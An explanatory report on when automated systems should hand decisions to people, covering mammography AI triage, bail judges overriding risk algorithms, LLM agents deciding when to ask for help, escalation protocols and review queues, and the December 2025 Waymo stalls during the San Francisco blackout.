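Radiologists can find cancers in mammograms that software rates as low risk. In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Both radiologists had scored 12 of those 107 as suspicious. If the software had cleared the 70% alone, the screening programme would have missed all 107. But that is about one cancer per 6,650 examinations, and the same 70% included 625 cancers that were found only between screenings, even though radiologists had read the images.

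These results all come from replaying old cases, in which the radiologists didn't know their answers would later be used to route work. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a randomized trial of 80,033 women summarized in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. This approach found one more cancer per 1,000 women with 44.3% less reading work. The software never decided alone, and it sorted women by risk, so the trial doesn't test an uncertainty trigger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

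### Judges who override an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who can overrule an algorithm. The algorithm, used in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

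Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as a lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigns cases to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and the behavior of those released by the most lenient judges indicates how the people other judges detained would have behaved. The comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so a judge doesn't look better just for being stricter.

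About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. On average, their decisions raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. About 10%, or roughly six judges, did better than the algorithm. These shares are rough. The standard error on the 90% is six percentage points, so the share who did better could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The data can't reliably rank individual judges, but judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so the differences between them aren't only luck.

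The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the better judges' advantage seems to come from how they used information it didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the pretrial report. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, and the weaker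 ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

Most judges in this study did worse even though they had extra information, which is the usual argument for a human reviewer. However, the study doesn't directly test escalation, because the judges saw every case and chose when to override. They might do better if a trigger sent them only the doubtful cases.

Reviewers' habits also change, which is a problem for a routing rule trained on their past decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Reviewers' decisions without a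 recommendation may therefore not predict their decisions with one.

A lender could check its own underwriters, but it would take a long time. It takes about 150 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish an underwriter whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one whose overrides are right 50% of the time. If four underwriters share the lender's 40 monthly overrides equally, each needs 15 months to make that many. It would take longer in practice, because declined loans have no repayment outcome.

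## AI agents that decide when to ask

The lender's model makes one decision per application. An AI agent that handled the whole loan would make dozens while reading the form, pulling the credit file, emailing the applicant and sending the money. At each step, it could act or ask a person. A threshold that suits a single decision can work badly when an agent applies it fifty times in a row.

### What fifty steps change

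Suppose an agent's trigger fires at 2% of its steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 50 of them without an interruption is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 64% of runs need a person at least once. To interrupt only 5% of runs, the agent could escalate no more than about one step in a thousand. Errors compound in the same way: an agent that gets 98% of its steps right makes at least one mistake in 64% of its 50-step runs.

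Real steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, the whole run has a 50% chance of success, but multiplying the two steps' chances gives 25%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run can't succeed. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated run. Doubtful steps can also cluster in a few difficult runs. Fewer than 64% of runs will then need a person, but those runs will need one several times.

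An agent can also make a mistake early and be confident in the steps that follow. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report by calendar quarter when the user meant fiscal quarters. The doubt is about which quarters to use. Fetching figures and adding up columns is easy, so high confidence in those later steps may be entirely justified. Entropy at step 30 measures doubt about that step, not about the earlier choice of quarters.

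*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether average token entropy over a whole run predicts failure in simulated customer-service conversations in retail and telecoms. For two models in these two domains, entropy had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In telecoms, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failing runs than towards the end of successful ones. The paper also notes that high entropy at a step may only mean that several actions are valid. For example, an agent evenly split between looking up a customer by phone number and by email address has an entropy of 1 bit, even though either choice is fine.

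Asking more often is a risky way to avoid this problem. Frequent questions tire people, as the approval prompts of coding agents show, and an interruption can also derail a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had a small critic model watch other agents and predict failure, which it did very well (AUROC 0.94). When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions that require facts from several sources, the best version of this intervention left one agent's success rate unchanged at 70% and cut another's from 64% to 38.5%.

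The arithmetic explains how a good predictor can do damage. Let p be the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that an interruption rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is above d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and interruptions rescued 12% of its failing runs and ruined 56% of its successful ones. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings gained 2.8. If the same agent had failed only half its tasks, the same rates would have cost it 22 points.

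Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before turning on interventions. Such a pilot takes little effort, but an agent that fails 89% of the time succeeds on only five or six of the 50 tasks, which is a small sample for estimating how often interruptions make an otherwise successful task fail.

### A gate with three conditions

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, set out an explicit gate for agents in office workflows. They worked from a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases from order to payment and about 1.6 million recorded events. They describe the state of a case by its latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice has to be checked against a goods receipt, the value band, and whether a person or a system acted last. That makes 668 possible states. The agent stops and hands the step to a person if any of three things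 is true:

- The state is rare, with fewer than 50 appearances in the records.
- The entropy of the next step is above a limit, such as 2 bits.
- The value at stake is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a state appears 400 times. The next step is to record an invoice 300 times, change a price 60 times and cancel a receipt 40 times. The probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the entropy is 1.05 bits, and the state passes the first two tests.

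The first test is meant to catch unfamiliar cases that entropy can miss. For example, a state that has appeared only three times, with the same next step each time, has an entropy of zero. The value scale is logarithmic, so if the largest average value for any state were £1 million, a score of 0.6 would correspond to about £4,000, not £600,000.

With the uncertainty limit at 2 bits, 72.2% of steps passed the gate, but only 49.6% of cases ran from start to finish without a person. At 1.5 bits, 53.3% of steps passed, but only 7.1% of cases finished without a person. The average case has about five decisions, so if escalations were independent, about 20% of cases would finish without a person at 2 bits and 4% at 1.5 bits. The actual shares were higher because escalations cluster in the same cases.

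The jump from 7.1% to 49.6% comes largely from a few states that many cases pass through. In the later part of the records, 33 states had an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits. They accounted for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. A company that wants fewer interruptions would therefore benefit from identifying the states that cause them. Better information at one state, such as the point where goods arrive, could spare more cases from interruption than a looser limit everywhere.

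Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple agent from the first 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. In each state that passed the gate, the agent took the step that had been most common.

| Entropy limit | Automatic steps that matched the records | Cases with no automatic mismatch | Cases with no mismatch and no person | Human steps per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
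| 2.0 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

These results are poor for an automated purchasing system, partly because of the limits. A limit of 2 bits lets the agent act when four next steps are equally likely and its best guess is right only a quarter of the time. A mismatch means only that the agent's step differed from the next one in the records, which isn't always a mistake, since sometimes either order would have been fine. The third column also counts every human step as correct. The exercise is useful because it shows the trade-off before a company has built any agent, using records it already has.

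### Handing uncertain steps to a stronger model

An agent can refer an uncertain step to another model instead of a person. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a cheap language model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and software computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the action's tokens. If the score is above the threshold, an expensive model reasons from scratch and the agent takes that model's action.

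They first checked where to measure the uncertainty. Another model labelled 2,411 steps from 100 runs as sensible or not. Mean token entropy over the proposed action identified the bad steps with an AUROC of 0.71. Entropy over the reasoning that led to the action, which the agent could have worded in many ways, had an AUROC of 0.60.

One study set the threshold by budget, choosing the value that would have produced about five calls to the expensive model per run. In a text game of household tasks with up to 50 steps, this threshold sent about 15% of steps to the expensive model.

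| Who decides | Tasks completed | Cost of 400 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Cheap model, random steps to the expensive one | 76.0% | $13.84 |
| Cheap model, uncertain steps to the expensive one | 79.0% | $15.39 |
| Expensive model alone | 79.3% | $52.44 |

Having a stronger model intervene occasionally improved results, and intervening at random steps produced about 70% of the improvement seen with uncertain steps. Choosing uncertain steps added three points, with a margin of error of two or three points on each figure.

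The calls came mostly late in the run. In this game, unlike in the telecoms conversations, the cheap model grew more uncertain as failing runs went on. The game may give clearer feedback, since a robot that keeps opening empty cupboards has evidence that something is wrong, while a customer-service conversation can proceed smoothly towards the wrong fix. Becoming uncertain late is better than not at all, but by then the agent has used many of its steps.

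Five calls per run is reasonable when a model answers in seconds, but a human reviewer would have been interrupted about 2,000 times over the same 400 runs.

### Asking as a stopping problem

With an ordinary trigger, an agent either acts or asks at each step. But it could also continue for one more step and then ask if it still needs to. Choosing when to ask is then an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping theory to a small model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer.

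In the main simulation, the small model writes its answer in 40 steps and is right 60% of the time. The larger model is right 90% of the time. A wrong answer costs 1, a handover costs 0.15, and each step costs 0.002. As the small model writes, software updates an estimate of its chance of being right. At the last step, it should hand over if that chance is below

0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75

which is the same rule the lender used for reviewers who make mistakes. At earlier steps, a short-sighted rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. Handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps, so the threshold starts higher, at 0.83. Since the small model starts with a 60% chance of being right, this rule hands over 62% of questions at the very first step, with hardly any evidence about them.

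The best rule accounts for the chance to ask later. Its threshold starts at 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last step. It hands over 40% of questions instead of 68%, and gets 96.0% right instead of 93.4%.

Waiting to hand over does little harm in this example because a partial answer commits nobody to anything. Waiting is riskier for an agent that sends emails or moves money. In the same model, handing over carries a total penalty of 0.25, including the larger model's own errors. If the penalty for one more step is higher than that, the agent should hand over immediately. The agent should therefore ask before taking a step it can't undo, but it can often run a search or write a draft before asking.

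Shaikh also made some of the answers that were bound to fail look like good ones. When 30% of the failing answers looked good, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager tracking only escalations would have thought the system was improving.

In a small test with real models on 257 programming tasks, the small model alone solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. The pair used about as many tokens as the small model alone because the small model abandoned so many answers early. The estimate of success began no better than guessing and reached an AUROC of 0.76 by the end, so asking early meant relying on weak evidence. Shaikh did not test the changing threshold on real models, so it is unclear how much the stopping theory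 adds in practice.

The theory also assumes that help is equally useful whenever it arrives. Gulati and colleagues tested this by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it partway through. They used a benchmark of short tasks involving software tools, and the table shows the share that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
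| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the user wants | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

An agent that is unsure what the user wants has to ask almost immediately. One that doesn't know which file to use can wait longer, perhaps because it can find some of the answer by searching. A late answer can be worse than none, as at the end of the second row, where the agent has to reconcile new instructions with finished work. But on code repairs, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through the task still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the trends.

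When the agents decided for themselves when to ask, their timing was poor. In 300 sessions with a simulated user who always had the answer, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, long after the best moment for a question about the goal. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

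### Where language models draw the line

Many agents have no explicit gate, so the language model itself decides whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose proof about the best threshold appears above, also ran experiments on how eight models make this choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks used records of real human decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

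Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a statistic (for example, lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700), then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The statistic indicated roughly how accurate a prediction would be, so differences in escalation reflected how much risk each model would accept.

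All eight models escalated less as the prediction's accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the fitted line predicts that they would escalate more than half of cases even when the prediction is certain to be right.

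Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% if it costs about eleven times as much. The prompts hadn't mentioned costs, so neither threshold was wrong. But a company that switched from one GPT-5 model to the other to save money would also change the implied cost of an error, relative to a review, fivefold, probably without noticing. Caution didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one but the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

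To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy statistic and measured how often the model escalated. If it escalated as often as it had when told its accuracy was 90%, they recorded its self-estimate as 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The method is indirect, and some of the escalation curves it relies on were uneven. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for particular types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

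In the next experiment, two models were told that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the best policy is to escalate when confidence is below 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between implementing and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
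| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. With reasoning, Qwen made more accurate predictions but escalated less, so it still implemented too many doubtful answers. GPT-5-mini improved with each change separately, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked answers that copy the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At 91% accuracy, the error rate is 9%. If errors are four times as costly as a review, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. If they are twenty times as costly, the result is 1.8 and it should escalate. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which it was not trained on.

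Training had taught the model the arithmetic of escalation but not how to judge its own accuracy, so it still depended on being given that figure. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the same sum correctly. It was still right about 84% of the time overall, because at extreme cost ratios any plausible figure leads to the same choice. At a ratio of four, where the figure matters, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

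### Where a correction helps

A working agent rarely gets a reliable accuracy figure for its next step, so developers fall back on uncertainty scores. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether those scores point to the right moment to step in. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, built on the open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, which used phone apps through code, did household tasks in a text game and shopped in a simulated store. Software then returned to every step except the last, inserted a correction, and let the agent continue to the end. There were four kinds of correction:

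- The agent's own model reflected on its progress.
- A critic checked the work in a copy of the environment.
- A stronger model chose the next action.
- An adviser drew on a list of common failures.

This produced about 82,000 continuations, so the researchers could see what a correction would have done at each point, not only where a trigger fired.

Uncertainty was a moderately good predictor of which runs would fail. On the phone-app tasks, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

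Uncertainty was close to useless for choosing which step to correct. Li and colleagues ranked the steps in each failing run by uncertainty and by how much a correction there had helped. They measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the correction was advice based on past failures, the match in a typical run was only 0.15, even for the best uncertainty score. That score, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own output, was one of the worst at detecting failure. A developer who picks the best failure detector and intervenes where it peaks is therefore likely to correct the wrong step.

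Corrections helped most in the middle of the runs they could save, not at the first step that a judge marked as wrong, which usually came in the last third.

On the phone-app tasks, correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their completion rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of correction. Some of this drop may be chance, because an agent that restarts from the same step can fail even without a correction. But in regular use, correcting every run once lowered Qwen's overall completion rate on these tasks by 9.9 points.

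Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured outcomes. It estimates how much a correction would help at each step, and a separate limit, set between 5% and 30%, caps the share of successful runs it may disturb. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Using it requires new measurements for each new agent and task, and access to token probabilities. Stated confidence was a weak substitute, since Gemma reported complete certainty at 86% of its steps.

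All four correctors were machines, as were the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* and the stronger models in the two handover studies, so these results apply to human review only by analogy. A person who knows what the user wanted might rescue runs that a critic can't, but a person who joins at step 30 without having followed the first 29 may give confident, unhelpful advice. Collecting 82,000 human corrections is impractical, but a developer could have an agent ask its users questions at randomly chosen steps for a few weeks and compare how the runs turn out.

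## What happens after a case is escalated

When a trigger fires, the case leaves the automated system, but nobody has decided it yet. An escalation protocol sets out what happens next. The lender might use this one for the electrician's application:

| Choice | The lender's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Who receives the case | An underwriter who knows self-employed applicants |
| What they see | The application, the credit file and the reason for the referral |
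| What they may do | Approve, decline, change the amount, ask for documents or pass the file to a senior underwriter |
| How long they have | Two working days |
| What the system does meanwhile | Holds the money, tells the applicant that a person is reviewing the file and requests recent bank statements |
| What happens if nobody answers | The file moves to a second underwriter, and the system never approves it by default |
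| What the lender records | The scores, the threshold, what the underwriter saw, the times, the decision and the reason |

Different cases may need different people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses remote assistants to answer specific questions from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a separate team in the United States handles emergency services and collisions. The car can reject an assistant's answer, so the assistants have less authority than the underwriter.

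A reviewer also needs a way to say "I can't tell". In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB, the US transport safety board, reports that an assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The car was right to escalate the case, but the assistant's answer was wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, notes that all seven claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it.

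According to Microsoft's design guidance, a handover can also fail because the signal is unclear or comes too late, or because the person doesn't know how to take over or what to do afterwards. The guidance also suggests falling back on a simpler automated system where one exists, so that people can focus on the cases that need them.

### If nobody answers

Every protocol has a default for escalated cases that no reviewer answers, even if nobody chose it. The system can stop, proceed, or do something limited that a person can later undo.

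| System | Stop | Proceed | Reversible middle course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan for the electrician | Pay nothing, and perhaps cost the applicant a job | Pay £12,000 | Pay £2,000 now and the rest after review |
| Driverless car at a dark traffic light | Wait in the lane and block traffic | Cross on its own judgement | Pull over out of traffic and keep asking |
| Hospital model unsure whether a patient with chest pain can go home | Leave the patient waiting untreated | Send the patient home | Move the patient to a monitored bed, repeat the tests and page a second doctor |

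If a borrower has a 15% chance of defaulting and would repay nothing after a default, paying out the whole loan has an expected loss of £1,800, compared with £300 for the smaller payment. A lender can usually wait two days anyway, but a hospital can't, because an untreated patient may get worse in that time.

For vehicles, the middle course is called the "minimal risk condition", which typically means pulling off to the side of the road. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles often do this if they can't reach a remote operator in time. The office notes in its report that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a car that reaches such a state from one that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

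### Withhold the prediction or show it with a warning

The lender must also decide whether to show the underwriter the model's uncertain prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs that both use an entropy threshold. In "selective abstention", the software withholds any prediction whose entropy exceeds the threshold, and the person judges alone. In "selective friction", the person sees every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones.

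Withholding the model's prediction protects the reviewer's independence. Underwriters who don't know that the model favours approval can't rely on it, and are more likely to look for the contracts. Withholding can also discard useful information. A prediction of 85% is uncertain by the lender's rule but still right far more often than chance. Sargeant and colleagues also point out that withholding assumes unaided people do better on uncertain cases, when a loan officer may be no better than the model at predicting the outcome. In their credit example, applicants with uncertain predictions wait longer, and their results depend more on which loan officer they get.

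A warning leaves the prediction visible and is meant to make the reviewer slow down. It fails if the reviewer accepts the prediction anyway or can't interpret the flag. A single flag also doesn't show how uncertain a prediction is. With an entropy threshold of 0.4 bits, predictions at 55% and 91% get the same flag.

Two of the earlier loan files show how much the outcome depends on whether the model or the underwriter is better at the case. Suppose underwriters who see a prediction adopt it without further work 40% of the time, and otherwise decide as they would have without it.

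| File | Model right | Underwriter right alone (prediction withheld) | Underwriter right with the prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrician, contracts available | 85% | 95% | 91% |
| Seasonal worker, a group underwriters misjudge | 75% | 65% | 69% |

The same habit loses four points on the electrician's file and gains four on the seasonal worker's. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds but say it is uncertain whether the warning improves decisions in practice. In the chest X-ray test described earlier, seeing the software's output barely improved radiologists' accuracy, though that test had no warning flag.

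A lender could have underwriters record a first judgement before they see the prediction. This takes longer, but underwriters form an independent opinion and can still use the prediction afterwards. The lender can also track how often the prediction changes their minds and whether those changes improve their decisions.

### How long a case waits

Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random. If review times also vary randomly, in the way that queueing theory usually assumes, the average time a case spends waiting and under review is

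1 / (cases cleared per hour − cases arriving per hour)

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time in the system |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

A manager who sees a reviewer idle for 10% of the day might add half a case an hour to fill the gap, but this would double the delay because the idle time absorbs random clusters of arrivals. Sharing a queue also reduces delay. If two reviewers each receive 9 cases an hour in separate queues, a case takes an average of an hour, including the wait, but this falls to 32 minutes if they share a queue.

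Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary (the variance divided by the square of the average). The table above assumes c² = 1. At 9 cases an hour, a case waits 9 × 1 × 6 = 54 minutes, and its review takes another 6. If nine reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 42, the average would still be 6 minutes, but c² would be 4 and the wait would be 135 minutes. Review times for escalated cases are likely to vary like this, since some cases need only a quick look while others require a phone call.

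Mistakes add to the load when they come back as complaints or corrections. If a tenth of the cases return for another review each time, a reviewer with 9 new cases an hour has 10 to review, and the backlog grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that, in their model, it becomes rational to check fewer outputs, and each less thoroughly, as the queue lengthens. This result is based on costs rather than observations of real reviewers, but it suggests that congestion lowers the quality of review as well as its speed.

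The lender can work out in advance how many applications it can escalate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition that applications per hour multiplied by the escalation rate must stay below the number of reviewers multiplied by the files each can clear per hour. The lender receives 1,000 applications a month, or 6.25 an hour over 160 working hours, and an underwriter clears three files an hour. One full-time underwriter can handle any escalation rate below 48%. An escalated file takes an average of 34 minutes, including waiting time, at a 20% escalation rate and more than five hours at 45%.

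### Thresholds that move with the queue

Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but each escalated case also delays the cases behind it. With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, the system should escalate cases when its confidence is below 95%. If the delay adds 25 to the review cost, that threshold falls to 70%, so the system should decide more cases itself when reviewers are busy.

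*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best escalation policy for a language model when escalated cases wait in a queue for experts. The main tests assign a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. Without the queue, the system would escalate any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the queue, the threshold is no higher than 69% even when no cases are waiting, and it drops as the queue grows.

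In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a model that sometimes becomes less reliable. They prove that the system should escalate less as the backlog grows, and more when the model is unreliable if the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion. These two adjustments conflict when the backlog grows while the model is unreliable, as may happen in a crisis.

They simulated content moderation with five reviewers:

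| Policy | Average cost | Severe error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold that responds to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold that responds to the queue and the model's reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

The comparison with the fixed threshold probably overstates the benefit of the other two policies. Under the fixed threshold, an average of only 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers were almost idle. A better fixed threshold would surely have sent them more cases. The paper's stated capacity of 7.5 cases a minute also doesn't match five reviewers who each clear 1.2, which gives 6 a minute. The comparison between the other two policies is more informative. Responding to reliability barely changed the total cost but cut severe errors by almost half.

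Changing the threshold can't make up for having too few reviewers. Wang and Rachev prove that if the safety limit requires more reviews than the reviewers can complete, the organization must break the limit, let the queue grow forever, hire more people or accept fewer cases. For example, if the lender had to review half its applications to keep errors below 2%, one underwriter could not keep up at any threshold that met the target. Software that loosens the error target on busy days without notifying anyone hides the shortage from the people who could fix it.

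### Why doubtful cases arrive together

The queueing formulas above assume that cases arrive independently, but a single event can make many cases uncertain at once. If a credit bureau's data feed fails, every application that day lacks the same information, and those the model would have scored at 97% may all drop into the review band.

Monthly averages don't show how long cases could wait after a sudden burst. Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 cases an hour but normally receives 5, so half the reviewer's time is free on average. If 100 extra cases arrive at once, the backlog shrinks by only 5 cases an hour and takes 20 hours to clear. If the reviewer takes cases in order, a case that arrives just after the burst waits about 10 hours.

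### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can cross, and waits for a reply.

Waymo (2026), in a filing to the state regulator, says its cars had no notable problems with dark traffic lights in the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

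Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. One car could stop several times, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people retrieved them after the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic. The count doesn't include how long each stop lasted, and at a hearing in March 2026 the company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

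According to a summary of evidence from that hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. First responders moved at least two cars themselves. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The burst therefore overloaded two queues, one for requests from the cars and one for calls from people trying to get them moved.

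According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. The cars could therefore probably have crossed safely without many of the checks. Each check takes a few seconds on an ordinary day, but the delays were much longer when hundreds of cars needed one at the same time.

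Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio isn't enough to judge whether staffing was adequate in December without the number of requests, which Waymo hasn't published. All seven companies in the Markey investigation refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

Waymo blames the volume of requests, but lost connections may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which Smith raised as a possible cause before Waymo gave its explanation. An emergency can increase the demand for human help and disrupt the connection to the people who provide it.

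Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it didn't cancel trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions from cars about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region no longer have to ask remote assistance about dark lights, a Waymo director explained (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a triage system and given its hotline staff more training.

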